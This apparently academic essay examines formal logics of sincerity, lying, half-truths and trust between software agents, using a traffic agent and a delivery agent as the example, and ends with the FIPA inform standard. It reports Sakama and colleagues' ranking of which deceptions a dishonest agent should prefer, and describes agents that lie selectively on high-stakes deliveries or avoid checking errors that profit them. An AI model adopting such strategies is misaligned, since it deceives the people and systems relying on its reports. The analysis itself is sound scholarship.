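¬COM x y p ∧ BEL x p ∧ INT x (¬BEL y p)

A job applicant who does not mention a criminal record withholds information. So does a householder who won't tell a robber where the valuables are, and Sakama and colleagues see nothing immoral in that.

A half-truth combines a true-seeming statement q with a false conclusion p. Its formula is long because the sender has to reason about how the receiver will reason:

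COM x y q ∧ BEL x q ∧ INT x (BEL y q)
∧ ¬BEL x (BEL y p) ∧ BEL x (BEL y (q → p))
∧ BEL x ¬p ∧ ¬COM x y ¬p ∧ INT x (BEL y p)

For example, John tells Mary that he has a permanent position at a company. He hopes she will conclude that he has a stable income and agree to marry him, but he knows the company is nearly bankrupt. The message about the raised barrier has the same structure. Sakama and colleagues classify half-truths as sincere because they define a sincere speaker as someone who believes what they say, but John is insincere under the sincerity axiom.

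The table compares three rules, assuming that whatever a sender intends is also one of its goals.

| Conduct | Assert only what you believe | Original axiom | Repaired axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie of either kind | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Bullshit | forbids | depends on the sender's other aims and expectations | depends on the sender's other aims |
| Withholding p from a receiver that stays undecided | permits | permits | permits |
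| Withholding a correction from a receiver that is sure to stay mistaken | permits | forbids | permits, unless the sender intends the mistake |
| Half-truth | permits | forbids | forbids |
| True statement with a foreseen but unintended misunderstanding | permits | forbids | permits |

Neither axiom gives a single answer about bullshit, because the definition leaves open what the sender hopes for. A salesperson who wants to be believed, and doesn't care whether the praise is true, breaks both axioms. One who chooses only worlds in which the product is good may keep both, like the traffic agent that forwarded an old reading and hoped it was still accurate. But most salespeople also want customers to think that they believe their own praise. Both axioms forbid that aim, because the salespeople know they don't believe it. The consultant wants clients to think the advice rests on expertise. If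 the consultant knows that it doesn't, both axioms forbid that aim too, however the stocks perform.

Sakama and colleagues also advise dishonest agents. An agent should never withhold information, bullshit or lie if a half-truth would get it what it wants. If a half-truth won't work, it should withhold information rather than bullshit, and bullshit rather than lie. They suggest that an agent caught telling a half-truth can perhaps still be trusted not to lie, while an agent caught lying cannot be trusted at all.

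This ranking puts half-truths at the opposite end from lies, but the axiom treats the two alike because in both cases the sender wants the receiver to believe something the sender thinks is false. The axiom's grouping seems more useful for a delivery agent choosing a route, since a trustworthy statement about the barrier does little to help if the sender chose it to lead the agent to a false conclusion. The ranking makes more sense as a guide to which statements an agent could later be caught out on.

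### Computing the effect of a lie

All of these definitions describe the sender, who has lied even if nobody believes the message. Deception, as philosophers generally use the term, requires that someone end up with a false belief. Determining whether a message deceives therefore requires a rule for how it changes the receiver's beliefs. The logician Hans van Ditmarsch supplied such rules in *Dynamics of Lying* (2014). He calls an announcement of p truthful if the speaker believes p beforehand, lying if the speaker believes ¬p, and bluffing if the speaker believes neither.

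The receiver can't tell which kind of announcement it is getting and treats every one as truthful. It therefore discards each world in which the speaker does not believe p. The speaker's own opinion of p does not change.

Suppose the delivery agent doesn't know whether the bridge is open or whether the traffic agent's sensor works. Four worlds are compatible with its beliefs. In Worlds 1 and 2, the sensor works and the traffic agent is right about the bridge. In Worlds 3 and 4, the sensor is broken and the traffic agent can't tell which of the two it is in. The traffic agent now announces that the bridge is open.

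| Real world | Bridge | Traffic agent believes | Announcement | Delivery agent's resulting beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | open | open | truthful | right about the bridge and about the traffic agent |
| World 2 | closed | closed | lying | wrong about both |
| World 3 | open | neither | bluffing | right about the bridge, wrong about the traffic agent |
| World 4 | closed | neither | bluffing | wrong about both |

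The delivery agent discards Worlds 2, 3 and 4, because in those worlds the traffic agent does not believe that the bridge is open. Only World 1 is left, so whichever world is real, the delivery agent now believes that the bridge is open and that the traffic agent believes so too.

In World 2, the traffic agent still believes that the bridge is closed, and it now believes that the delivery agent thinks it is open. The original sincerity axiom rules out foreseeing this outcome. Although the bluffer in Worlds 3 and 4 can't be sure that the delivery agent will be wrong about the bridge, it can be sure that the agent will be wrong about the bluffer, which is enough to forbid the announcement under the original axiom.

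Van Ditmarsch's logic has no operator for goals. It represents trust entirely by how the receiver updates its beliefs, so a trusting delivery agent and a lying traffic agent can appear in the same model, which the 1996 theory does not allow.

Such complete trust can also make an agent's beliefs inconsistent. If the delivery agent already believes that the bridge is closed, only Worlds 2 and 4 are compatible with its beliefs, and the announcement makes it discard both. With no worlds left, it believes every proposition, including contradictions. Van Ditmarsch calls this kind of receiver credulous. He also describes a sceptical receiver, which accepts only announcements consistent with its existing beliefs, and a receiver that revises its existing beliefs to fit the announcement.

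### Whether a lie can be the right choice

Suppose hijackers ask the traffic agent which bridge the van will use. Many people would want it to name the wrong one, and a designer might want a program that can consider doing so. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic for such choices. Icard and colleagues had to relax the standard precondition in agent communication languages that a sender believe what it asserts, because a program has no lies to evaluate if every well-formed assertion is sincere.

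Their system classifies a statement by comparing it with the speaker's beliefs and the facts. A statement is honest if the speaker believes it and dishonest otherwise. An honest statement is an "objective truth" if it is true and an "erroneous truth" if it is false. A dishonest statement is an "objective lie" if it is false and an "erroneous lie" if it happens to be true.

They test it on a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, the fascist Falangists interrogate Pablo about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is with his family, but Ramon has moved to a cemetery. Pablo first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. When pressed again, Pablo says that Ramon is in the cemetery, and the Falangists find Ramon there and kill him.

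The program judges these lies by several moral theories:

- On a theory modelled on Kant's, both lies are wrong because Pablo was dishonest. Kant also held a liar answerable for the harm that follows, since speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether what they say is true.
- On a theory modelled on Benjamin Constant's, both are permissible. One version excuses them because murderers have no right to the truth, the other because honesty would have had worse consequences.
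- Judged by the consequences Pablo expected, the best choice is to say Madrid and escape while the Falangists search there.
- Judged by actual consequences, the Madrid lie is permissible and the cemetery lie is not.

The two versions of Constant's theory give different answers when the questioner is a good friend of Pablo's who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. The version based on the right to the truth now forbids the lie, while the version based on consequences still permits it.

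Icard and colleagues use agreement between belief and statement as a proxy for honesty, and do not represent an intention to deceive. Their notion is therefore close to "assert only what you believe" and, like that rule, misses deception by statements the speaker believes. If Pablo had truthfully said that Ramon has cousins in Madrid, hoping to send the Falangists there, he would have counted as honest. The system also assumes that a speaker who does not believe a claim believes it is false, so it cannot represent bullshit and would classify a bluffer as a liar.

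Under the sincerity axiom, Pablo's two lies are equally insincere, because each time he wants the Falangists to believe something he thinks is false. The 1996 theory would not allow him to tell either lie, or allow the traffic agent to send the hijackers to the wrong bridge. The agent could refuse to answer. But if the hijackers were already waiting at the wrong bridge, and the agent was sure they would stay there, the original axiom would not even let it keep quiet and go on with its work.

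## Agents that are sincere but mistaken

A sincere traffic agent with a faulty sensor can still send a van to a closed bridge. To get from the message to the bridge, the delivery agent has to take two steps:

- Sincerity: the traffic agent said that the bridge is open, so it believes that it is.
- Competence: the traffic agent believes that the bridge is open, so it is open.

The sincerity axiom supports only the sincerity step. By Theorem 1, an assertion implies that the sender believes its content, but not that the content is true. The one exception is a message about the sender's own mind, such as "I believe that the bridge is open", since introspection makes an agent right about its own beliefs.

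The competence step is easy to take without noticing. The philosopher David Lewis held that a language rests on a convention of truthfulness and trust, by which speakers try never to say anything untrue and hearers expect this of them. Žarnić (2013), in *Logical normativity in communication ethics*, reconstructs how a hearer reasons on this account. The hearer concludes that the speaker believes p, adds the premise that p is true if the speaker believes it, and so comes to believe p. Žarnić bases the added premise on the speaker's truthfulness. But a traffic agent with a faulty sensor can also try never to say anything untrue, and its messages will then match its beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. The premise therefore needs support beyond the speaker's truthfulness.

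### Treating a source as an expert

In 1985 Cohen and Levesque supplied a condition that does the work of the competence step. The receiver y treats the sender x as an expert on p when

BEL y (BEL x p) → BEL y p

Perrault later made the same inference a default for all hearers. Combined with Theorem 1, this inference lets the delivery agent form a belief about the bridge from an assertion.

The condition describes the delivery agent's disposition and doesn't depend on the traffic agent's record. It can hold even if the traffic agent's sensor has been broken for a year, or fail even if the traffic agent has never made a mistake.

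The condition doesn't determine how the delivery agent will respond to a message. It is an "if … then" statement, which is true whenever its first half is false. A delivery agent that has no idea what the traffic agent believes therefore meets the condition, even if it suspects that the sensor is broken. When a message arrives, the delivery agent can either accept the message's content or reject it and stop meeting the condition. A designer who wants the receiver to rely on the source has to require that the condition still hold after each message.

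Cohen and Levesque also defined a property of the source itself, which they called competence. An agent is competent about p if it is right whenever it thinks that p will be true after some action. Their example is an electrician, who forms correct plans about electrical matters. They used the definition to prove that committed agents eventually get things done, but it also applies to agents that supply information. If the action consists of doing nothing, the definition implies

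BEL x p → p

A delivery agent that believes this formula about the traffic agent also treats the traffic agent as an expert. It believes that if the traffic agent believes the bridge is open, then the bridge is open. So if it also thinks the traffic agent believes the bridge is open, it will conclude that the bridge is open. The converse fails, because before any message arrives, the suspicious delivery agent meets the expert condition but does not believe that the traffic agent is competent.

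### Six properties of a source

The computer scientist Robert Demolombe separated sincerity and competence from four other properties that a receiver might care about. *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources* (Amgoud and Demolombe, 2014) defines all six as the conditionals below, where COM again stands for communication.

| Property of the source | Formula | Applied to the bridge |
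|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | COM x y p → BEL x p | If it says the bridge is open, it believes so. |
| Competence | BEL x p → p | If it believes the bridge is open, the bridge is open. |
| Validity | COM x y p → p | If it says the bridge is open, the bridge is open. |
| Cooperativity | BEL x p → COM x y p | If it believes the bridge is open, it says so. |
| Vigilance | p → BEL x p | If the bridge is open, it believes so. |
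| Completeness | p → COM x y p | If the bridge is open, it says so. |

Trusting a source in one of these respects means believing the corresponding formula. Trust is specific to a proposition, so a patient can trust a doctor about one diagnosis but not another.

Sincerity and competence together imply validity, which is what a delivery agent wants from a message, but neither is enough alone. Amgoud and Demolombe describe a patient who trusts a doctor's competence about cancer but suspects that the doctor would hide bad news. If the doctor says there is no cancer, the patient won't believe it.

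Vigilance and cooperativity together imply completeness, which lets a receiver learn from silence. If a guard's job is to warn residents when the elevator fails, residents who trust the guard's completeness can infer that the elevator is working when they hear no warning. The sincerity axiom doesn't support this inference, since a sincere agent may keep what it knows to itself. A delivery agent that has heard nothing about a bridge closure can't conclude from the axiom that the bridge is open.

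A source can also be valid without being sincere or competent. In Amgoud and Demolombe's example, a doctor passes on a diagnosis made by a sincere and competent assistant. The patient can rely on the diagnosis even if the doctor is neither sincere nor competent, because the doctor's own opinion plays no part in it.

A mistaken belief and a lie can also cancel out. Suppose the traffic agent's sensor is wired backwards, so that the agent believes the bridge is closed whenever it is open. If the agent also always lies about what it believes, every message it sends about the bridge is true. A delivery agent that checked only whether past messages were true would find no errors until an engineer fixed the wiring, after which every message would be false.

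### Two logics of trust

A logic of trust can represent the two steps separately or combine them. Churn-Jung Liau's 2003 logic, BIT, has operators for belief, acquired information and trust, where trust means trust in another agent's judgement. In *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, Leturc and Bonnet (2018) compare BIT with their own logic. In BIT, if the delivery agent believes that it has received p from the traffic agent, and trusts the traffic agent about p, then it believes p. This rule combines the two steps, since the delivery agent reaches a conclusion about the bridge directly from the information, with no step about what the traffic agent believes.

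Their own logic covers only the sincerity step. If y trusts in the sincerity of x about p, then

BEL y (BEL x p)

The two logics give different results when sources disagree. Suppose the traffic agent says the bridge is open and the river authority says it is closed. In Liau's BIT, a delivery agent that believes it has received both statements cannot trust both sources, because it would then believe a contradiction. In Leturc and Bonnet's logic it can trust both, because two agents can be sincere even when one of them is wrong.

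The two logics also differ on whether an agent can trust a single source about both p and ¬p. BIT allows this, which is useful before asking a question, when the answer could be either. Leturc and Bonnet forbid it because they think a sincere agent must be consistent. They compare this to how police officers trust witnesses until they hear contradictory information.

That comparison seems too harsh on honest mistakes. At nine, the traffic agent may say that the bridge was open at eight. At ten, after finding a fault in its sensor, it may say that the bridge was closed at eight. It was sincere both times. But the logic cannot represent when an agent held a belief, so the delivery agent has to withdraw its trust in one of the messages, even though the correction is, if anything, a sign of good faith.

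Leturc and Bonnet also show that trust in sincerity does not pass along a chain of agents. If a dispatcher sincerely says that it trusts the traffic agent's sincerity about the bridge, the delivery agent need not trust the traffic agent, because the dispatcher could be wrong about the traffic agent's sincerity. The delivery agent can conclude only that the dispatcher believes the traffic agent believes the bridge is open. Under the 1996 axiom, every agent already trusts every other agent's sincerity, so the dispatcher's endorsement is unnecessary. But the axiom doesn't help if the dispatcher vouches for the traffic agent's competence, because the dispatcher could be wrong about that.

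### Trustworthy speakers

Philosophers of testimony divide trustworthiness in the same way. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) calls a speaker trustworthy about a particular utterance if the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent about its content. By competence she means that if the speaker sincerely asserted p on that occasion, p would be true. Because the definition applies to a single utterance, a habitual liar can sometimes meet it.

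Fricker considered defining trustworthiness by the plain conditional "if the speaker asserts p, then p", but rejected it because it is true whenever p is true, whatever the speaker is like. The same objection applies to Demolombe's formula for validity. A delivery agent that sees the bridge is open will believe "if this source says that the bridge is open, it is open" about every source, including one that guesses. Fricker wanted trustworthiness to depend on the speaker, so that a hearer who discovers it learns something about the speaker. Her definition also excludes would-be liars who tell the truth by accident, because their utterances aren't sincere.

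She argues mainly against the view that hearers may presume any speaker trustworthy unless they come across strong evidence to the contrary. She replies that a hearer should always be assessing the speaker, if only by staying alert for signs of trouble. In that assessment, the hearer can assume sincerity by default, but can assume competence by default only on subjects about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast, or familiar objects in front of them. On other subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

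By this standard, the delivery agent should by default believe someone standing beside the bridge about whether it is open, but it would have to know something about a distant sensor before believing a program that relies on it.

Fricker thinks insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, whereas an honest mistake is harder to detect. A short message in a fixed format has no tone of voice, so the delivery agent also loses most of the clues to insincerity. It has to rely on records, other sources and information about the traffic agent's purposes.

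Dewhu (2010), in *Take My Word for It*, argues that language users are obliged to take speakers as sincere unless there is reason to doubt them, because communication would otherwise be impossible. Dewhu objects to basing this presumption on evidence about how people behave. Smith and Cohen's axiom similarly builds sincerity into the framework instead of establishing it case by case. Dewhu's rule gives way to contrary evidence, for instance when a neighbour claims that aliens abducted her, but the axiom has no such exception. Neither the rule nor the axiom supports a similar presumption about competence.

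The British philosopher Bernard Williams divided truthfulness into two virtues, Sincerity and Accuracy. A review of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains sincerity as expressing what one actually believes, and accuracy as investigating carefully before believing it. Williams argued that people need to cooperate, that cooperation requires trust, and that trust requires both virtues. Levine's *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities* explains that being sincere about one's beliefs is not much good if they are childish fantasies, and that struggling to understand reality is not much good if one keeps the results to oneself.

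An agent can be accurate in this sense without being competent, because accuracy is about effort rather than being right. The review gives the example of someone who shouts that a bear is coming whenever an enemy approaches in a convincing bear suit. The speaker is sincere and as careful as anyone could expect, but the warning is false. Conversely, a traffic agent that never tests its sensor is careless even if the sensor never fails.

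### Two ways to be right nine times in ten

A single false belief about the bridge is enough to violate the competence formula. Most real sources are right some of the time, and basic probability theory shows how sincerity and competence combine in them.

Let r be the probability that the traffic agent's belief about the bridge is correct, and h the probability that it reports what it believes. Otherwise it reports the opposite. Assume that it always believes one thing or the other, that its honesty doesn't depend on whether it is right, and that both probabilities are the same whether the bridge is open or closed. A message is then correct in two cases: the agent is right and honest, or it is wrong and dishonest. The probability of a correct message is

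hr + (1 − h)(1 − r)

| Source | r | h | Probability of a correct message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest, sometimes mistaken | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always right, sometimes dishonest | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sometimes mistaken and sometimes dishonest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Usually mistaken and always dishonest | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| No better than a coin toss | 0.5 | any value | 0.5 |

Exchanging r and h leaves the result unchanged, so if the delivery agent only counts correct messages, it can't tell an honest source with a poor sensor from a well-informed source that lies now and then. The usually mistaken liar sends correct messages just as often. If a source lies more often than not, better information makes its messages less likely to be correct.

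A message from a source with a score of 0.9 is also less than 90% likely to be true when it reports something unlikely. Suppose the bridge is open on ten mornings in a hundred and closed for repairs on the rest. A source that is right 90% of the time will say "open" on nine of the ten open mornings and, wrongly, on nine of the ninety closed ones. Only nine of its eighteen "open" messages are true, so receiving one raises the probability that the bridge is open from 0.1 to only 0.5.

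This holds whether the false messages come from errors or from lies. It also shows how a sincere agent can be careless. Suppose a traffic agent has a sensor that is right 90% of the time, and knows how seldom the bridge is open. It should be undecided when the sensor reads "open". If it believes and reports each reading, it is sincere, but it has ignored evidence it already had.

### Where error and insincerity part

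The two sources with a score of 0.9 behave differently once the delivery agent can consult others. If three honest agents use separate sensors, and each is wrong one time in ten for reasons unconnected with the others, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. It would be right just as often if three well-informed agents each lied one day in ten, at random and independently. But liars often have the same reasons to lie. If the three agents agree to lie on the same one day in ten, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Even one liar can make the majority less reliable. If two honest agents are each right 90% of the time and a third knows the truth but always contradicts it, the majority is right only when both honest agents are, which is 81% of the time. The delivery agent would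 be right more often, 90% of the time, if it relied on one honest agent and ignored the other two.

A liar can also choose when to mislead. Suppose that ten vans in a hundred carry urgent medicine, and that reaching a closed bridge costs €5,000 for one of these vans and €50 for any other. An honest agent that makes ten mistakes at random will on average mislead one van carrying medicine and nine others, at a total cost of €5,450. A rival's agent that lies only to the ten vans carrying medicine will cost €50,000. Both agents are right about ninety bridges out of a hundred, and a delivery agent that tested the liar only on ordinary deliveries would find no errors.

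Honest errors are not timed to do harm, but they can still happen at bad times. Ice may jam a sensor on the same mornings that it closes the bridge. The overall score may then be 90%, but the score is much lower on the mornings when the delivery agent most needs a warning.

Errors also don't average out when they have a common cause. Three agents that faithfully report the same sensor are right or wrong together, so their majority is right only as often as the sensor. If the agents add errors of their own, consulting more of them averages out those errors but not the sensor's. Suppose the sensor is right 95% of the time, and each agent is right 90% of the time because the agents sometimes misread the sensor, independently of one another. A majority of three is then right about 94% of the time, and adding more agents can't raise that above 95%.

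Passing a message through a chain of sincere agents makes it less reliable, the opposite of the effect of taking a vote. Suppose the traffic agent reads the sensor, a dispatcher reads the traffic agent's message, and a clerk reads the dispatcher's. Each independently misreads its input one time in ten, then honestly reports what it believes. All three are right 72.9% of the time. In another 2.7% of cases, two of them make mistakes that cancel out, so the final message is correct 75.6% of the time. With ten stages, the figure falls to about 55%, little better than a coin toss.

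### Whether to trust a careless agent

There are good reasons to prefer a sincere but careless agent to a liar with the same score. The sincere agent's errors don't depend on what the delivery agent has at stake, so its record on ordinary deliveries is some guide to how it will do on important ones. It will also change its message when it finds a mistake, as the axiom requires.

The delivery agent can also ask the traffic agent questions. Theorem 1 applies to everything the traffic agent asserts, including what it says about its own methods. If the traffic agent is asked when it last tested the sensor, it will give the answer it believes, perhaps "three weeks ago", and the delivery agent can use that to decide how much to discount its reports. If the traffic agent were a liar, its answer would be no more reliable than its original message.

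However, a false report that a bridge is open delays the van just as much when the report is sincere. For a single trip, the delivery agent needs to know how likely the message is to be correct, and a well-informed agent that lies one time in twenty may serve it better than an honest one that is wrong one time in three. A careless agent may also give no sign of its carelessness, because in this logic an agent thinks it knows whatever it believes. A traffic agent that believes every reading will therefore report a doubtful one as confidently as a good one.

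The more serious objection is that an agent can benefit from its own ignorance. Suppose the traffic agent's owner collects a fee for each van the agent sends towards the bridge. The agent believes an old reading that shows the bridge is open, and it could check that reading against a camera. If the camera showed that the bridge was closed, the agent would have to stop, but until it checks, it can keep sending vans in good faith. The sincerity axiom restricts what an agent may aim for given its beliefs, but not how it forms those beliefs, so an agent that profits from an error has a reason not to discover it.

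This kind of carelessness shares the worst feature of lying, which is that the errors serve the sender's interests. Trusting a careless agent therefore seems reasonable when that agent gains nothing from its mistakes and the delivery agent can measure how often they occur. Sincerity offers little protection when the careless agent does gain from its mistakes.

### Whether good faith requires checking

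Smith and Cohen use "good faith" to mean that no agent wants another to hold a false belief. A traffic agent that never tests its sensor can meet that standard. Grice's two maxims of quality, which Žarnić quotes, are stricter, because they forbid speakers to say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for. A sincere agent asserts only what it believes, so it follows the first maxim, but the axiom does not require it to follow the second.

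How much evidence is adequate depends partly on how hard it is to get. An account of Williams's book in The New York Review of Books describes accuracy as doing one's utmost, "within reasonable limits", to have the best evidence possible.

The bridge example illustrates where such limits might lie. Suppose the alternative road adds 15 minutes to the van's journey and driving to a closed bridge adds 60. The traffic agent's sensor, which is right 90% of the time, reads "open". A camera could show for certain whether the bridge is open, but using it would hold the van for 5 minutes.

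- If the bridge is open on half of all mornings, the reading makes it 90% likely that it is open now. Driving straight there adds 6 minutes on average (10% of 60). Waiting for the camera adds 6.5 minutes: the 5-minute wait, plus a 10% chance of the 15-minute detour. Checking isn't quite worth it.
- If the bridge is open on only one morning in ten, the reading makes it only 50% likely. The best choice without a check is to take the other road, which adds 15 minutes. Waiting for the camera adds 12.5 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile.

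Requiring a check of every message would therefore waste time, but forbidding checks would waste more on some roads. The calculation also needs information that the two agents may hold separately, since the traffic agent knows about the sensor and the delivery agent knows how serious a delay would be.

The philosopher Richard Moran connects sincerity with a duty to give reasons. According to Putriningrum's *The Importance of Sincerity*, Moran compares telling someone something to making a promise. The speaker assures the hearer that it is true and takes responsibility for justifying it. If Moran is right, a traffic agent that says a bridge is open but can't say why it believes this has failed to back up its assurance, even if it never meant to deceive anyone.

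Putriningrum doubts that sincerity alone gives the hearer much reason to think that speakers can justify what they said. People often speak sincerely on the spur of the moment, when they may be confused, self-deceived or unaware that they have taken on any responsibility. Williams had likewise treated guarding against self-deception and wishful thinking as part of accuracy, not sincerity. For the design of agents, it seems clearer to keep the duty to be sincere separate from the duty to justify what one says. A rule that a sender must supply its evidence on request can be added to the sincerity axiom, which then ensures that the sender believes the evidence it supplies.

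### Stating one's uncertainty

When checking is impractical, a sender can still say how sure it is. Taken literally, the logic already requires this of a traffic agent that accepts its sensor may be wrong. Such an agent doesn't believe that the bridge is open, so it can't assert that it is, but it can assert that the sensor reads "open" or that the bridge is probably open.

Few practical agents could work with such a strict notion of belief, because hardly anything about a road is certain. A designer might instead say that the traffic agent believes whatever it considers at least 90% likely. But in the logic, agents also believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose the traffic agent gives each of ten bridges a 90% chance of being open. If the bridges are independent, the probability that all ten are open is only about 35%, so the agent would believe that each bridge is open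 but not that all of them are. The designer has to give up either the threshold or the assumption that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

Numerical probabilities avoid the problem and help a receiver that has to make a decision. With the figures given above, the van should head for the bridge only if the bridge is more than 75% likely to be open. If the sender reports anything it thinks more likely than not, "open" could mean 60% or 99%, and the delivery agent would send the van to the bridge only at 99%.

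If the traffic agent says the bridge is "50% likely" to be open and has already allowed for how rarely it is open, the delivery agent must not allow for that again. It is safer for the traffic agent to send the reading and its error rate, as in "the sensor reads open, and it is right 90% of the time", and let the receiver combine this with what else it knows. Naming the sensor also helps, because a receiver with three such messages can then tell whether it has three pieces of evidence or one piece repeated. In a relay, the clerk can pass on the original reading and its source along with its own conclusion, so that the receiver can check for copying errors.

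A sincere agent can, however, be mistaken about how often it is mistaken. Suppose the traffic agent believes and reports that its sensor is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. The bridge is open one morning in ten, and today the traffic agent reports that it is open. A delivery agent that accepts the 99% figure will calculate that the bridge is about 92% likely to be open and send the van, but the true probability is 50%. The traffic agent did not check its figure, but it concealed nothing and stated its uncertainty as it understood it. The delivery agent's best protection is to keep its own record of how often such messages turn out to be true.

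## Sincerity in the FIPA message standard

A delivery agent can record how often a traffic agent's messages turn out to be true, but it has no record when the first message arrives. It can still rely on a definition of the message if the programmers on both sides have accepted the same one. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association of companies and universities registered in Geneva, set out to supply such definitions. Its definition of informing requires the sender to believe what it sends.

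### From a telephone service to a standard

The definition came from France Télécom, whose researchers had built ARTIMIS, a program that conversed with people in ordinary language. They demonstrated it on a laboratory version of a telephone directory of voice services. In 1997 Sadek, Bretier and Panaget submitted ARTIMIS's message language, ARCOL, to FIPA in their *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*. ARCOL's logic resembles Cohen and Levesque's, and its agents' beliefs are likewise consistent, introspective and possibly mistaken.

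It was easy to assume that a directory service would be sincere, since a company that runs one has little reason to mislead its callers. FIPA wanted a language for agents from any company, and it kept ARCOL's main formulas. The *Communicative Act Library* (FIPA, 2002), which became a standard on 3 December 2002, sets out these formulas and defines 22 types of message.

An agent that conforms to the standard has to support only one of these message types, a reply meaning that it did not understand. If it uses any of the others, it must use them as the library defines them. This prevents firms that follow the standard from giving "inform" different meanings, as the two firms with their own message types for telling did.

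### The inform message

This is how the traffic agent would tell the delivery agent that the bridge is open:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name traffic-agent)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name delivery-agent))
  :content "open(bridge)"
  :language Prolog
  :ontology city-roads)
```

The content is in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and the ontology is a shared vocabulary that fixes what "open" and "bridge" refer to. The message contains nothing about beliefs. Those come in through the word "inform", for which the library gives a precondition and an intended effect. In the notation used here, the precondition is

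BEL x p ∧ ¬BEL x (VIEW y p)

and the intended effect is

BEL y p

VIEW y p means that y believes p, believes ¬p, or thinks one of the two more likely than not without believing it. The traffic agent must therefore believe that the bridge is open, and must not believe that the delivery agent already has a view on whether it is open.

FIPA treats the sender's belief in what it says as a condition of its *ability* to inform. In Austin's account of speech acts, an insincere statement is an abuse, meaning that the speaker still performs the act. Under FIPA's condition it is a misfire, so no informing takes place.

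The other half of the precondition concerns relevance. An agent cannot rationally intend to bring about something it believes is already true. A traffic agent that thinks the delivery agent already believes the bridge is open therefore has no reason to inform it. The precondition only rules out informing when the traffic agent already thinks this, so the traffic agent does not have to find out what the delivery agent believes. Smith and Cohen's definition of an attempt is stricter, because it requires the sender to believe that the goal has not yet been reached.

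ARCOL's first version of the precondition ruled out only a receiver that the sender thought already believed p. Sadek and colleagues then tightened it so that it would not overlap with those of two other message types, confirm and disconfirm. They wanted an agent never to have to choose between two messages that would serve the same purpose equally well. For a traffic agent that believes the bridge is open, the message types divide up as follows.

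| What the traffic agent believes about the delivery agent | Message it can send |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it has no view | inform it that the bridge is open |
| It thinks the bridge is probably open | confirm that the bridge is open |
| It thinks the bridge is closed, or probably closed | disconfirm that the bridge is closed |
| It already believes the bridge is open | none |
| It has made up its mind, but the traffic agent doesn't know which way | none |

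The last row looks like an oversight. Suppose the traffic agent knows that the delivery agent has consulted a map and believed it, but doesn't know whether the map shows the bridge as open. The traffic agent can't inform, because it believes the delivery agent has a view. It can't confirm or disconfirm either, because each requires a belief about what that view is. It would first have to ask the delivery agent what it thinks, even if the van is already approaching the turning.

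The intended effect of an inform also commits the sender to more than Smith and Cohen's assertion does. In the standard's logic, an agent that intends to inform also intends the effect, and intentions persist, as in Cohen and Levesque's theory. If the delivery agent accepts that the traffic agent believes the bridge is open but thinks this belief is wrong, an assertion has succeeded. An inform, however, leaves the traffic agent with an unfulfilled intention. Strictly speaking, a traffic agent that only wants to put its opinion on record therefore cannot inform anyone.

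Most of the library's other message types build on informing, so the sincerity requirement for informing also applies to them. For example, an agent that agrees to a request informs the requester that it intends to do what was asked. A traffic agent that agrees to keep the barrier raised without intending to do so breaks the same rule as one that lies about the bridge. Agreeing only reports an intention, however, and does not create the joint commitment that a request and a confirmation create in Smith and Cohen's theory.

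### What the receiver may conclude

According to FIPA, an inform message entitles the receiver to believe that the sender believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then believes the content depends on its trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability". The delivery agent may therefore conclude that the traffic agent believes the bridge is open, but it must decide for itself whether to send the van.

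Reliability is what the previous discussion of mistaken agents called competence. The same phrase also mentions sincerity, which is odder. If the delivery agent is entitled to believe that the traffic agent believes the bridge is open, it has already accepted that the traffic agent is sincere, and should only have to judge whether it is competent.

The formal annex to the library makes the difficulty sharper. Let d stand for "x has just informed y that p". Under a principle in the annex, every agent, including the sender x, believes that if d is true, then x believes p.

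1. BEL x (d → BEL x p). This is the principle, applied to the sender.
2. BEL x d. Suppose the traffic agent believes that it has just informed the delivery agent that the bridge is open.
3. BEL x (BEL x p). This follows from steps 1 and 2, because agents believe what follows from their beliefs.
4. BEL x p. By introspection, the traffic agent does believe that the bridge is open.

An agent that knows it has informed another is therefore sincere. Much the same result follows from the sincerity axiom by Theorem 1, but FIPA's designers built it in directly. Both approaches have the same awkward consequence. A traffic agent that sends the message above while believing the bridge is closed cannot believe that it has *informed* anyone, although it knows exactly which characters it sent.

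One can reconcile the principle with the remark about trust by distinguishing a message's text from the act of informing. When the delivery agent receives a text that begins with "inform" and trusts the sender's sincerity, it takes the text to be a genuine act of informing and draws the corresponding conclusions. If it doesn't trust the sender's sincerity, it treats the text as something else that the library doesn't name.

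The wording of the principle also changed between the submission and the standard, though the formula stayed the same. Sadek and colleagues wrote that an agent that observes such an act "has to come to believe" that its lasting preconditions hold. FIPA wrote that the agent is entitled to believe this. That suits dealings between strangers better, because the delivery agent can choose not to believe. Under FIPA's wording, if the traffic agent lies, the delivery agent's conclusion is false but justified by the standard, and the traffic agent's designers are at fault.

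### Agents with something to hide

The library describes the sender as sincere in its entries for confirm, disconfirm and inform. In a footnote to the word "sincere" in the confirm and disconfirm entries, FIPA concedes that an agent might arguably have reasons not to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but places such cases beyond the specification's current scope. The inform entry doesn't include this footnote.

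The footnote leaves an insincere agent's messages without a meaning, so the delivery agent cannot use the standard to interpret them. The footnote still doesn't permit agents to be insincere.

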